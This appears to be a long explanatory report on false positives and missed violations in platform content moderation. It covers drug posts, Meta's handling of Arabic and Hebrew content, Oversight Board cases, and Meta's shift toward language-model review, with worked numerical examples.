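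Gomes and Sultan report that when Release, a British drugs charity, added the word "drugs" to its Instagram account name, Instagram stopped recommending the account to other users and flagged three older posts. The posts had not changed, so the new name apparently caused the review. This is only one account, but the case is close to a matched test, so it is better evidence that Instagram reacted to a keyword than a removed post alone would be.

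Patients and clinics report similar problems with posts about medicines. *Meta Must Stop Silencing Reproductive Health Information* (Pinsof and York, 2026) describes how the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, collected nearly 100 reports of removed or suppressed posts about reproductive health. EFF judged that almost none of the posts had broken the platforms' stated rules. Meta often cited its ban on drug sales. For instance, the Miscarriage+Abortion Hotline lost posts that explained how to obtain medication legally.

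The people in this collection came forward with complaints, and the collection has no record of similar posts that stayed online. It therefore shows that the problem recurs but can't be used to calculate a false positive rate. The same limit applies to the Australian cases and to older ones, such as Facebook's 2018 deletion of Sesh Safety, a harm reduction group with 50,000 members that itself removed any posts dealing drugs.

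Restored posts are stronger evidence of mistakes, because the platform reversed its own decision. Facebook restored posts by two American harm reduction groups after a VICE reporter asked about them. EFF also found accounts that were restored only after press attention or help from someone inside Meta. These cases can't give an error rate either, because they depend on who attracts attention.

AIVL and EFF both want people to review more of these decisions, and AIVL wants a person to check a health organisation's post before software removes it. Human review would help when software flags a post for naming a drug, but it would not have kept the Adderall and ayahuasca posts up, because human reviewers removed both and upheld the removals on appeal.

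### Drug sales that stay online

Platforms also miss obvious sales. Tech.co's *Investigation* reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 452 adverts for drugs on Meta's services in 15 weeks, 405 of them on Instagram. The group searched for ordinary drug names such as "OxyContin" and "codeine", so coded language can't explain why Meta missed them. In the Adderall case, the Board cited a US association of pharmacy boards, which said that posts trying to sell the same medicines had stayed on Facebook.

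The count of 452 adverts is a minimum, because a keyword search finds only sellers who use the keywords. It can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody outside Meta knows how many drug adverts the company rejected in the same period.

A post can also break the rules in a way that its image and text don't show. An Instagram user described taking ketamine for anxiety and depression, as a patient might, but the post was a paid promotion. Meta left it up, and the Oversight Board overturned that decision, saying that Meta may be enforcing its restrictions on drug promotion inconsistently. According to Gizmodo, Meta admitted that it doesn't check every post with a "paid partnership" label against its rules for such posts. To detect this violation, a classifier would have needed the label as well as the image and text.

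Drug sales that moderation misses can do serious harm. Studies cited by Gomes and Sultan found that the people who buy and sell drugs on social media are mainly young recreational users, who may not know what a pill contains. The warning that preceded the ban on KnowYourStuffNZ's communications lead was about a dangerous stimulant sold as MDMA. Even a small amount of a nitazene can kill. None of this evidence links a particular missed post to an overdose, so it can't show how many deaths better detection would prevent.

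A platform could catch more sellers by lowering its threshold, but it would probably remove more warnings too. The benefit might also be brief because sellers can easily create new accounts, as the study of drug trafficking on Twitter notes. A drug-checking service that loses its page, however, also loses the followers who would have seen its next alert.

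## Arabic and Hebrew posts on Meta's platforms

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem grew into fighting between Israel and Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza. Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing their posts. The Oversight Board later called for an independent check of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew posts without bias, and Meta let an outside organisation examine some of its internal data.

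Meta hired Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a sustainability and human rights consultancy. In *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* (2022), BSR concluded that Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew and missed more harmful content in Hebrew.

### What BSR could measure

BSR interviewed Meta employees and people affected by the company's decisions. It also studied individual removals and internal data on how software and reviewers had handled Arabic and Hebrew posts from Israel and Palestine. It published no error rates, because it did not consider the data reliable enough.

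BSR adjusted wrongful removals for the number of Arabic and Hebrew speakers, which doesn't give a false positive rate. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 Arabic speakers write 20 harmless posts each and 1,000 Hebrew speakers write 10 each. If Meta wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts in both languages, it removes 200 in Arabic and 100 in Hebrew. Arabic speakers lose twice as many posts per person, although both languages have the same 1% false positive rate. BSR also had no data on how often posts in either language broke the rules.

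The evidence that Meta missed more harmful posts in Hebrew is weaker. Meta had no measure of the harmful posts it missed, so BSR relied on internal documents and interviews. BSR also found errors in the opposite direction, where Meta removed some harmless posts by Israelis and left some incitement against Israelis online.

### Where the errors arose

BSR named several likely causes, which the table sorts by where the problem arose.

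| Source of the problem | Arabic | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Probably less accurate on Palestinian Arabic than on other dialects | No working classifier for hostile speech |
| Reviewers | Some may not have known the dialect or local context | Knew the language and context, but Meta had just lost some of them |
| Rules | A ban on praising Hamas, even as a government | Known Israeli extremist groups missing from Meta's list of dangerous organisations, according to civil society groups |
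| Keyword list | Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results | None reported |

Meta's lack of a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech (hate and calls for violence) could explain both of BSR's main findings. Without one, Meta's software was less likely to find a threat in Hebrew before a user reported it, but also less likely to flag a harmless Hebrew post by mistake.

Spoken Arabic varies a great deal between countries. MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021) describes leaked company documents showing that both software and reviewers struggled with the dialects. Reviewers' mistakes can also affect the software by ending up in the classifier's training data. BSR thought this was likely but did not measure it, and advised Meta to investigate.

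Lien and Vishwanath, in *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation*, cite an internal Facebook document that gives a 77% error rate for software that detects terrorist content in Arabic. They don't explain what it is a percentage of. It may mean that 77% of the flagged posts were harmless, which would be a precision of 23%.

A worker at an outsourcing company, not a classifier, caused the hashtag error by copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, an armed group. Meta then hid #AlAqsa, which people were using to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

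Meta's rules also caused problems. They ban praise of organisations the company considers dangerous, partly because of US law on terrorism. A Palestinian in Gaza who praised the local government could break the rule, while an Israeli who praised theirs would not. Even a perfectly accurate classifier would enforce this difference. The penalties were also unusually severe, and when Meta removed a post by mistake, the strike stayed on the account unless the user appealed.

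### Unintentional bias and Meta's reply

BSR found several instances of unintentional bias at Meta against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, meaning that apparently neutral rules or practices affected them differently. It found no evidence of intentional bias, in which a company deliberately treats some people differently.

By this definition, the ban on praising Hamas is enough to establish unintentional bias, regardless of the error rates. BSR was more cautious about the software and reviewers. It wrote that the differences between the Arabic and Hebrew systems "may have resulted in unintentional bias", and its data could not support a stronger claim.

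Meta (2022) agreed to carry out ten of BSR's 21 recommendations in full and four in part, and to consider six more. It rejected one, which asked it to fund research on what counterterrorism law requires of social media companies. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier, but warned that classifiers need large amounts of text, so accurate ones are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages. Meta also said that publishing its reply did not mean it accepted BSR's findings or methods.

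### Lower thresholds in October 2023

On 7 October 2023, attackers led by Hamas killed an estimated 1,200 people in Israel and took about 240 hostage. Israel began a military campaign in Gaza that had killed more than 18,000 people by mid-December, according to Gaza's health ministry. Hateful comments surged on Instagram, and Meta made its automatic filters stricter.

Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* summarises a Wall Street Journal report on Meta's new moderation settings. Meta's software had acted on comments it rated at least 80% likely to break the rules. The company lowered this threshold to 40% for the region, including Israel and Lebanon. Hateful comments kept coming from Palestinian areas, so Meta lowered it to 25% there. The original story, *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Purnell, Schechner and Horwitz, 2023), describes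 objections from Muslim employees, who pointed out that Meta had promised to apply its rules equally everywhere.

To see what such a change does, suppose people in one area write 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 break the rules. Suppose also that the classifier's scores are well calibrated, so that 30% of the comments with a score of 0.30 break the rules.

| Threshold | Harmful comments caught | Harmless comments hidden | Harmless share of all hidden comments |
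|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 0.40 | 1,500 | 500 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 40% |

In an example with invented counts, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.40 catches 600 more harmful comments and hides 400 more harmless ones. Lowering it again to 0.25 catches only 300 more harmful comments and hides another 700 harmless ones. Whatever the counts, if the scores are calibrated, between 60% and 75% of the comments that score from 0.25 to 0.40 are harmless.

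A Meta spokesperson said that more comments from Palestinian areas broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same result as elsewhere. Suppose a second area also has 100,000 comments, but twice as many of them are harmful and twice as many fall into each score range above 0.25. With a threshold of 0.40, 1,000 harmful comments would stay online there, compared with 500 in the first area. Lowering the threshold there to 0.25 would leave 400 online, so readers in the two areas would see roughly the same amount of abuse, as Meta intended.

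The second area would lose 2,400 of its 96,000 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 2.5%, compared with 0.5% in the first. If both areas used a threshold of 0.40, the second area's rate would be about 1%. In this example, the difference in prevalence doubles the false positive rate, and the lower threshold more than doubles it again.

The real scores may also have been poorly calibrated. Purnell and colleagues report that Meta's tools performed poorly on Palestinian Arabic and sometimes lacked enough Hebrew text to work well. If the classifier mistook harmless Palestinian comments for abuse, a score of 0.30 would have meant less than a 30% chance of a violation. If Meta also used the classifier to count the comments that broke its rules, these mistakes would have inflated the count and helped to justify the lower threshold.

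Meta gave the Oversight Board a less detailed account, saying it had temporarily lowered thresholds for graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Board's decisions don't mention a separate setting for Palestinian areas. Meta had not restored the old thresholds by 11 December.

### Two war videos

In November 2023, an Instagram user posted a video apparently filmed after a strike on or near Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza City. It showed injured and apparently dead people, including children, and the caption condemned the attack in Arabic and English. According to the Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* (2023), Meta's software removed the post because of a classifier score, then rejected the user's appeal because the classifiers indicated high confidence. No person looked at the post at either stage, so the appeal had little chance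 of correcting a classifier's mistake.

The rule bans videos that show internal organs outside a medical setting. Meta later said it could not tell whether this video showed any, so the classifier's confidence seems to have been misplaced. The Board thought the lower threshold might have contributed to the removal. But if the score was as high as Meta's explanation suggests, the software might have removed the video at the old threshold too.

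Even a better video classifier would not have solved the whole problem. Meta generally allows graphic footage that raises awareness of human rights abuses, but its rule on internal organs had no such exception and didn't let reviewers add a warning screen instead of removing the post. If the video had clearly shown organs, the rule would have required its removal even if a classifier had interpreted the caption perfectly. Meta restored the post with a warning screen after the Board took up the case.

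The other video came from the 7 October attack and showed a woman begging her kidnappers not to kill her as they drove her away on a motorbike. About a week later, a Facebook user posted it and urged people to watch it to understand the horror of the attack. Meta had added the video to a matching bank, and its software removed the post.

The Oversight Board found in *Hostages Kidnapped From Israel* (2023) that this removal had followed Meta's rules, which banned all footage of the moment of a designated terrorist attack if it showed victims, even when the user was condemning the attack. The Board supported the ban at first because such videos can humiliate hostages and help their captors. But families soon began sharing such videos to campaign for the hostages' release, and the woman's family used this one.

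Meta began to allow the hostage videos around 20 October, but only from accounts on a list that guarantees extra human review. It extended the exception to everyone on 16 November and did not announce it until 5 December. The Board considered this too slow. For almost four weeks, only users on the list could post the videos, and better software would not have changed this.

The Board described the two cases as typical of the appeals it was receiving from the region. They show that automation removed important footage from both sides of the war, but two cases are too few to establish which side had more footage removed.

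### What 1,050 complaints can show

In October 2023, Human Rights Watch asked people in English, Arabic and Hebrew to report any suppression of content about Israel and Palestine. Researchers reviewed 1,285 reports for the organization's *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023). They excluded reports with too little evidence and those where they couldn't confirm that the content was peaceful. Of the remaining 1,050 cases, 1,049 involved support for Palestinians and one involved support for Israel.

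The number of cases from each side depends partly on who heard about Human Rights Watch's request and responded, so the collection doesn't show that Meta suppressed pro-Palestinian content 1,049 times as often. Suppose Meta wrongly removes 1,000 posts from each side, each by a different person. If half of the people on one side respond but only one in a thousand does on the other, the collection will contain 500 cases from one side and one from the other. Human Rights Watch warns that its cases may not reflect the overall distribution of removals. Comparing removal rates would require a random sample of posts from both sides, including those that Meta left online.

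The collection is better evidence of what kinds of mistakes Meta makes. Meta cited its rule against nudity when it removed several users' posts of a picture of a dead father holding his dead daughter, although both were clothed. An image classifier, a human reviewer or a matching bank could have caused this. Hundreds of people reported that Meta had removed comments such as "Ceasefire Now" as spam. Spam filters may flag a short phrase because many people post it, whatever its politics. Comparing how Meta treated these comments and equally repetitive slogans in support of Israel would show whether the content mattered too.

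In hundreds of other cases, Meta removed neutral mentions of Hamas. Its rules allowed neutral discussion but told reviewers to remove a post if the author's intention was unclear. A classifier or reviewer may have missed the context, but the rule then required removal. Over 300 users provided evidence that they could not appeal.

Most of the cases were in English, so reviewers' or classifiers' trouble with Palestinian Arabic can't explain them. Better handling of dialects would therefore solve only part of the problem.

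Human Rights Watch also blames government requests. It cites press reports that Israeli prosecutors sent platforms 9,500 removal requests between 7 October and mid-November 2023, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and that platforms complied with 94%. Meta doesn't tell users when it removed their post because of such a request, so some removals that look like classifier errors may have resulted from government requests.

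### What Meta has changed

Meta (2023) reported that it would add software to recognise Arabic dialects. Recognising dialects makes it easier to find a suitable reviewer but doesn't directly make a hostile speech classifier more accurate. In November 2024, the company launched a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect. Meta (2025) expects this to reduce errors but has published no error rates from before or after the change. Experiments on Arabic memes suggest that matching the dialect may not be enough, since a model can process the dialect correctly and still classify an attack as a joke.

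Meta (2024) also narrowed the ban on "praise" of dangerous organisations to "glorification" and allowed more discussion of elections, peace agreements and human rights. But the company still removes references to Hamas if the user's intention is unclear, so the revised rule could cause some of the same removals that Human Rights Watch documented.

Internal documents described in The Guardian's *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents* (2024) show that Meta had no accuracy score for its moderation decisions in Hebrew. For Arabic and other languages, it had experts check samples of decisions and calculate such a score. A former employee blamed a shortage of Hebrew-speaking reviewers, while Meta said that it checked Hebrew decisions in other ways. Without comparable scores, even Meta may not know whether its Hebrew classifier has reduced the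 difference between its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew.

The documents also contain a rule that better classifiers would not make fairer. During the war, Meta removed calls to boycott "Jewish shops" or "Muslim shops" but allowed calls to boycott "Arab stores". Meta explained that it treated boycotts based on nationality as political speech, so it also allowed calls to boycott Israeli shops. The director of 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, objected that Israelis belong to one state, while Arabs live in many.

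By June 2025, Meta counted 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as complete. It had dropped four, including one to track how much hate targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims. The company cited limited resources and other priorities.

That decision makes it harder to judge the effects of Meta's move in January 2025 to remove fewer posts automatically and rely more on user reports. The Anti-Defamation League, a US group that campaigns against antisemitism, argues in *How Meta's Content Moderation Practices Risk Turning Instagram into a Hub for Hate* that antisemitism on Meta's platforms rose dramatically after the change. Meta rejects this, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Regular figures on antisemitic posts from before and after the change could have helped settle the dispute.

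Complaints about both kinds of error have continued. 7amleh's *Harvest of Incitement*, a study of online incitement against Palestinians harvesting olives, includes an analysis of 52 Hebrew-language Facebook posts. Arria (2026), in *Power & Pushback*, describes a new report on 3,520 cases in which Meta restricted content about Palestine. The report is apparently the five-year study that 7amleh (2026) mentions in its mid-year report. Neither the posts nor the cases can show whether errors became rarer after Meta launched its dialect system.

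Governments also continue to request removals. Biddle (2026) reports in *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* that Israel urged Meta to take down posts supporting Iran. Meta has promised since 2021 to publish how many posts it removes under its own rules after such requests, but in December 2025 it was still working out how to count them.

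## Two wrongful removals: an Indigenous artwork and a cartoon of police

Human Rights Watch often could not tell whether software, a reviewer or a rule had caused a particular removal. In two other cases, the Oversight Board got Meta to explain most of the steps. In the first, software flagged an artwork for review, and human reviewers misread it. In the second, people banned a cartoon by mistake, and software then correctly recognised copies of it.

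### An artwork about the Kamloops school

In May 2021, a First Nation in British Columbia announced that it had found unmarked graves at the former Kamloops Indian Residential School. At least 150,000 Indigenous children went through Canada's residential schools, and the authorities had often taken them from their families by force. A national commission concluded that at least 4,100 of them died there, many from mistreatment or neglect.

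That August, an Indigenous artist posted a picture on Facebook of a wampum belt, a traditional art form that records stories and agreements in woven shells. The artist had titled the belt "Kill the Indian / Save the Man". The phrase comes from Richard Henry Pratt, a US army officer who founded the first federal boarding school for Native Americans. It sums up the policy of forcing children to give up their culture.

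According to the Oversight Board's *Wampum belt* decision, one classifier gave the post a fairly low confidence score for hate speech. Another predicted that many people would see it. Neither score led to an automatic removal, but together they sent the post to a human reviewer.

Checking a doubtful post can make sense if it is likely to spread. A hypothetical post with a 20% chance of being hate speech and 10,000 expected views would produce 2,000 views of hate speech on average, while one with an 80% chance and 100 expected views would produce 80. But the Board pointed out that this approach also increases the risk of wrongly removing powerful art against hatred.

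A reviewer in the Asia-Pacific region judged the post to be hate speech and removed it the day after it went up. By then, more than 4,000 people had viewed it and none had reported it. The artist appealed, and a second reviewer in the same region agreed with the first. Meta admitted the mistake only after the Board selected the case. It restored the post on 27 August but didn't tell the artist until 30 September, two days after the Board asked to see the message.

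### Why the post was clear

On its own, "Kill the Indian" could be a call for violence, but Meta's rules allow people to quote hate speech to condemn it or raise awareness, as long as their intention is clear. This post put the title in quotation marks, listed the scenes on the belt, including "Theft of the Innocent" and "Bring Our Children Home", and explained what had happened at Kamloops. The artist apologised for any pain the work might cause survivors and wrote that its "sole purpose is to bring awareness to this horrific story".

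The Board thought the meaning would have been clear even without that last statement, because the belt and the text showed events from the victims' side. Meta said that a reviewer didn't need to know where the phrase came from to make the right decision. Anyone who read the whole text could have understood the post without interpreting the belt, so better image recognition was not essential either.

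### Why the second review did not help

Meta couldn't explain why both reviewers were wrong, because reviewers don't record their reasons. The Board suggested they may have had too little time or training, or known little about North American history. Their instructions may also have contributed. Meta told reviewers to remove hate speech if the user's intention was unclear, and warned them that even a clear statement of intent would not always be enough to keep a post up.

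An appeal to a second reviewer corrects far fewer mistakes if both reviewers tend to misread the same kind of post. Suppose reviewers wrongly remove 10% of ordinary harmless posts but 50% of posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, and everyone appeals.

| Harmless posts sent for review | Number | Removed at first | Still removed after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary posts | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
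| Posts that quote hate speech to condemn it | 100 | 50 | 25 |

Appeals reduce the number of mistakes in both groups but make the outcome more unequal. Before appeals, people who condemn hate speech are five times as likely as the other group to lose a post by mistake, and afterward they are 25 times as likely.

Nobody knows how often Meta wrongly removes posts like these. Meta measured how accurately it enforced its hate speech rules overall, but not how well it recognised posts that condemn hate speech. It had also never studied wrongful removals of art or of posts by Indigenous people. The Oversight Board asked for data on the classifier's performance and thresholds, but Meta said it didn't have time to prepare them.

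### Meta's response on the wampum belt

The Board recommended telling reviewers when a user has contested the first decision, and testing whether this makes them more accurate. Meta replied in *Oversight Board Selects Case Regarding a Post Depicting Indigenous Artwork* that it had already studied the question. In a 2018 experiment, users could explain their appeal in a text box, and reviewers knew that someone had already reviewed the post. Only 2% of the information users provided supported reversing the decision. Many users simply expressed anger or disagreed with the rules.

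This result shows that most explanations were of little use. The Board had asked whether the reviewers became more accurate, and the result doesn't show that. In a second experiment, in 2020, users could also choose a reason from a menu, such as that Facebook had misunderstood the context. Meta said the results suggested that choosing a reason could affect decisions. A menu might have helped the artist more than a text box, because the post already contained the explanation and the reviewers needed a reason to look for it.

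The Board also wanted Meta to test how accurately it recognised permitted uses of hate speech, and whether reviewers from other regions did worse. In January 2022, Meta was still considering whether such a test was feasible. Reviewers didn't record why they had judged a post harmless, so the company had no ready-made sample of permitted uses and would have needed experts to label one.

Meta did make the simplest change. Meta (2023) reported that since February of that year, it had told users when an appeal to the Board led it to reverse a decision. It was still testing a way for users to indicate that their post might fall under an exception. The underlying problem extends beyond this artwork, as Meta also lists a later Board decision on five posts that used slurs positively or to refer to the people who wrote them.

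### The cartoon in the matching bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing in Colombia, a Facebook user posted a cartoon in a comment. It imitated the national police crest but showed three officers with raised batons kicking and beating a person on the ground. The Spanish text named the police and added "Bolillo y Pata", or "Baton and Kick".

Meta's software removed the comment 16 months later because the cartoon matched one in a bank of images used to enforce its rule on criminal organisations. The comment had been viewed three times. On appeal, a reviewer upheld the removal but cited the rule against incitement to violence instead. Meta later told the Oversight Board that the cartoon broke neither rule.

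The software also removed copies of the cartoon that other people had posted. Users appealed 215 of these removals and won 210 of the appeals (98%). The user whose case reached the Board was apparently one of the five who lost. The Board hears appeals only from users who have already lost an appeal to Meta, so it might never have learned of the problem if Meta's reviewers had decided all 215 correctly.

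The published decision doesn't include the date when the cartoon entered the bank, so the total time it spent there is unknown. Around the time of the user's removal, the number of removals and successful appeals set off an automatic alert to Meta's engineers. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board brought the case to Meta's attention. Meta then reversed all the remaining removals and any resulting strikes and account restrictions.

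### How one entry removes thousands of posts

If Meta followed its two-reviewer rule for this kind of bank, two people misjudged the cartoon once, and the software then applied their decision to every copy it found. A more accurate matching program would have found more copies without correcting their mistake.

Meta knows how many copies it removed but did not allow the Board to publish the number, arguing that it didn't reflect the quality of the banks. The Board called the number significant. The 215 appeals set a minimum, and the total depends on what share of people appealed. Many people may not bother to appeal over an old comment that hardly anyone saw. If one in ten appealed, Meta removed about 2,150 copies, and if one in fifty did, it removed about 10,750.

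The speed of correction also matters. In another invented example, an image enters a bank by mistake and the software removes 100 new copies a day, or 3,000 in 30 days. But if 5% of the users appeal, reviewers decide each appeal within two days, and the software stops using an entry after three successful appeals, the first day's five appeals would probably stop the removals by about the third day, after some 300 copies.

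This would help less if Meta also checked old posts against the bank, as it evidently did for the cartoon. The software could then remove years of copies before anyone had time to appeal. In that case, Meta would need to restore every copy once it found the mistake, including those whose owners hadn't appealed.

### Appeals as a warning signal

A successful appeal normally reveals a mistake about one post. When several posts contain the same image, a few successful appeals are good evidence that the image doesn't belong in the bank. Suppose that one in 100 banked images is a mistake, that appeals over those images succeed 98% of the time, and that reviewers wrongly restore a real violation 10% of the time. If the first three appeals over an image all succeed, there is about a 90% chance that it was banked by mistake. Meta had much more evidence than that, since 210 of 215 appeals succeeded.

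The calculation assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently and that the caption doesn't matter. If some people post a terrorist image as propaganda and others post it in news reports, many appeals may succeed even though the image belongs in the bank. Meta would then need to judge the copies separately instead of removing the image from the bank.

A low success rate for appeals doesn't prove that a bank is accurate, because reviewers can repeat the original mistake. If they had misread the cartoon as consistently as they misread the wampum belt, most appeals would have failed, and Meta would have taken this as confirmation that the bank was accurate.

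### What Meta changed in its banks

The Board recommended that Meta review a banked image when many appeals against its removal succeed, set a time limit for removing wrong entries from the banks, and publish how often each policy's banks contain mistakes.

In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed in part to the first two recommendations. It expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which stops removals of an image after a small number of successful appeals if they make up a reasonable share of the total. Staff then check whether the image should stay in the bank. For some established banks, teams were already identifying images with many appeals within 48 hours.

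Meta refused to publish error rates for the banks, arguing that the rates would be confusing out of context because a later step can correct an earlier mistake. In the Colombian case, reviewers later corrected 210 removals, but the image stayed in the bank and could cause more removals.

By May 2023, Meta required at least three reviewers to agree before adding an image to some banks. This protects well against careless mistakes. If each reviewer independently misjudges 10% of images, two reviewers will both misjudge an image 1% of the time, and three will all misjudge it 0.1% of the time. But if each reviewer misjudges a certain kind of image half the time, adding a third reviewer only reduces the rate of shared mistakes from 25% to 12.5%.

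Meta (2023) set up a group to advise the teams that run the banks, and that November declared its partial work on the first recommendation complete. The Board had asked Meta to confirm publicly that frequent successful appeals would trigger a review in every bank that targets violations. Meta didn't do this, and said the group was still working on the procedures. It made the time limit a long-term project and did not expect to report on it again until the third quarter of 2024.

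### Which remedy fits which mistake

The reviewers who removed the wampum belt post needed to consider all of it. The most useful remedies would be clearer guidance on quoted hate speech, a prompt to check for exceptions on appeal, and review of such posts by people who know the history. Counting successful appeals would not have helped, because there was one post and its only appeal failed.

The most urgent remedy for the cartoon was to delete it from the bank. Better guidance might have prevented the original mistake, but once the image was in the bank, the software matched copies of it regardless of their meaning.

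Mistakes in a bank should also be easier to find, because they leave a group of identical posts with similar appeal results. Misreadings of quoted hate speech are spread across thousands of different posts, and each may look like an isolated error. To find a pattern, Meta would have to collect and label a sample, which it had not yet agreed to do.

### A drill track removed after police requests

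In a third case, the original removal did not come from a classifier or a matching bank. The Oversight Board's *UK drill music* (2022) decision concerns a 21-second clip of "Secrets Not Safe" by the rapper Chinx (OS), which an Instagram account promoting British music posted in January 2022. Drill is a kind of rap popular in Britain, particularly among young Black people. Its artists often describe violence in the first person, and boasting is part of the genre, so listeners can't assume the lyrics are true.

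London's Metropolitan Police emailed Meta asking it to review all posts containing the track, saying the track could lead to retaliation between gangs. A specialist team decided that the clip contained a veiled threat and removed it. Because of an error at Meta, the user could appeal to an ordinary reviewer, who restored the clip. Meta removed it again eight days later, after a second police request. The ordinary reviewer's decision is only weak evidence that the clip was harmless, because Meta doesn't let such reviewers apply the rule on veiled threats and doesn't give them the information from the police.

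That rule required two signals: a reference to violence, and evidence from local context or the person threatened that the words could be dangerous now. The Board agreed that the lyrics referred to a shooting in 2017. The police had both reported the track and supplied the local context, but the Board did not find enough evidence of a present threat, such as a complaint from a target or earlier lyrics that had led to violence.

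Meta had also misunderstood the slang. It took "mash" to mean cannabis and "bun" to mean high, but the Board's experts said the words meant "gun" and "shot". The correct translation makes the verse more violent, yet the Board concluded that it was not a credible threat. Human or automated review therefore has to consider the dialect, what people in the genre normally say, and whether anything outside the song suggests that this artist means it.

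Meta did have reasons to be cautious. London had high levels of gun and knife violence, which particularly affected Black communities, and the company had to decide quickly. It cited a report by Policy Exchange, a think tank, that linked about a quarter of the city's gang murders to drill. Meta later acknowledged that criminologists had criticised the report, and 49 experts and professional organisations had signed a letter accusing the report of confusing correlation with causation. The Board accepted that reasonable people could disagree about the clip.

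Meta used software only after it had made its decision. Staff removed 52 other posts with the track and added the clip to a matching bank, which led to 112 automatic removals by late August. Meta also removed Chinx (OS)'s own post, and the resulting strike put his account over the limit for a permanent ban. Meta deleted the account six months later, so the Board could not review his post.

According to the police's corrected figures, they sent platforms and streaming services 992 requests between June 2021 and May 2022, all about drill, which led to 879 removals. Meta's platforms received 28 of these requests and removed content in response to 24. Even if Meta judged every request by the same standard, the resulting removals would all affect drill because the requests did, and testing a classifier for bias would not detect this.

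Meta carried out several of the Board's recommendations. It added language on the importance of artistic expression to its rules (Meta, 2023). In April 2023, it began letting users appeal eligible decisions by its specialist teams to the Board. Later that year, it explained publicly that a veiled threat requires both a threat and supporting context.

The Board had also asked Meta to report how many requests it receives from each government agency and how many it rejects. In the second half of 2025, Meta closed that recommendation as partly implemented, pointing to case studies and to its reports for the European Union and Türkiye. Neither report covers requests from the Metropolitan Police.

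## What platforms report about their errors as language models take over review

Meta would not publish how often its matching banks contain mistakes, and it had never measured how often reviewers remove posts that quote hate speech to condemn it. Since 2025, it has published overall figures for its wrongful removals. During 2026, it gave much of its human reviewers' work to language models. In Meta's own tests, these models make fewer mistakes than people. All these figures are averages, so they don't show whether the change helps the groups whose posts Meta has misread in the past.

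### From one or two mistakes in ten removals to about one

In January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals may have been mistakes, which would put the precision of its removals between 80% and 90%. It raised the thresholds for automatic removal, focused its software on severe violations such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and relied mostly on user reports for less severe ones.

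Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures. More than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct, so up to one removal in ten on Facebook and up to about one in eight on Instagram was a mistake. The January estimate was so rough that it is hard to tell how much had improved. Facebook at least halved its share of mistaken removals if that share was two in ten before the change, but the share may hardly have changed if it was only one in ten.

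Meta also reports its wrongful removals as a share of everything people posted, which was less than 0.1%. It removed less than 1% of all content, and if a tenth of those removals were mistakes, they made up less than 0.1% of the total. Since nearly all content is harmless, this figure is close to the false positive rate. Meta counts "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content per quarter, and 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million. The real number of mistakes could be far lower, because Meta gives only an upper limit.

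Neither figure covers missed violations, which higher thresholds should increase. For those, Meta cites prevalence, which it says stayed the same in most areas. Measured prevalence rose in the third quarter for nudity and violent content on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook, but reviewers had also begun to label the samples differently, so readers can't separate the effects of the labels and the thresholds. In the next quarter, the prevalence of violent content on Facebook fell from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%, which Meta attributes to adjustments to its detection software.

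A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta reports that its mistake rate held steady in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". If precision is normally 90%, doubling the wrong removals lowers it to about 82%. But if the bug lasted three days, it would add only about 3% to the quarter's wrong removals, too little to notice in the published figure. Those three days might still be critical for someone organising a protest or running for office.

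The announcement gives global precision figures and doesn't break them down by language, country or rule. The figures count only removed content, so they exclude wrongly disabled accounts.

### Language models take over half of the review requests

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems "over the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). Each system would take over only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods.

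Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, relays a Financial Times report that language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests by June. For some kinds of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year. A Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), attributes the figure of one half to people familiar with the matter and says the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year.

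Half of review requests is a smaller share of all moderation, because classifiers and matching banks already remove many posts without review. But review is where a person could correct the software. If a language model reviewing posts tends to misclassify the same ones as the classifier, it will leave the classifier's mistakes uncorrected and widen the gap between groups, as a second human reviewer did in the example of quoted hate speech. Törnberg's matched test makes it plausible that language models and classifiers make the same mistakes on African American English.

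Meta reported in March that, in early tests, its new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught and reduced user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by over 80%. They also caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of these results covers threats, hate speech or graphic violence, where a classifier is more likely to mistake a harmless post for a harmful one because of its dialect or context.

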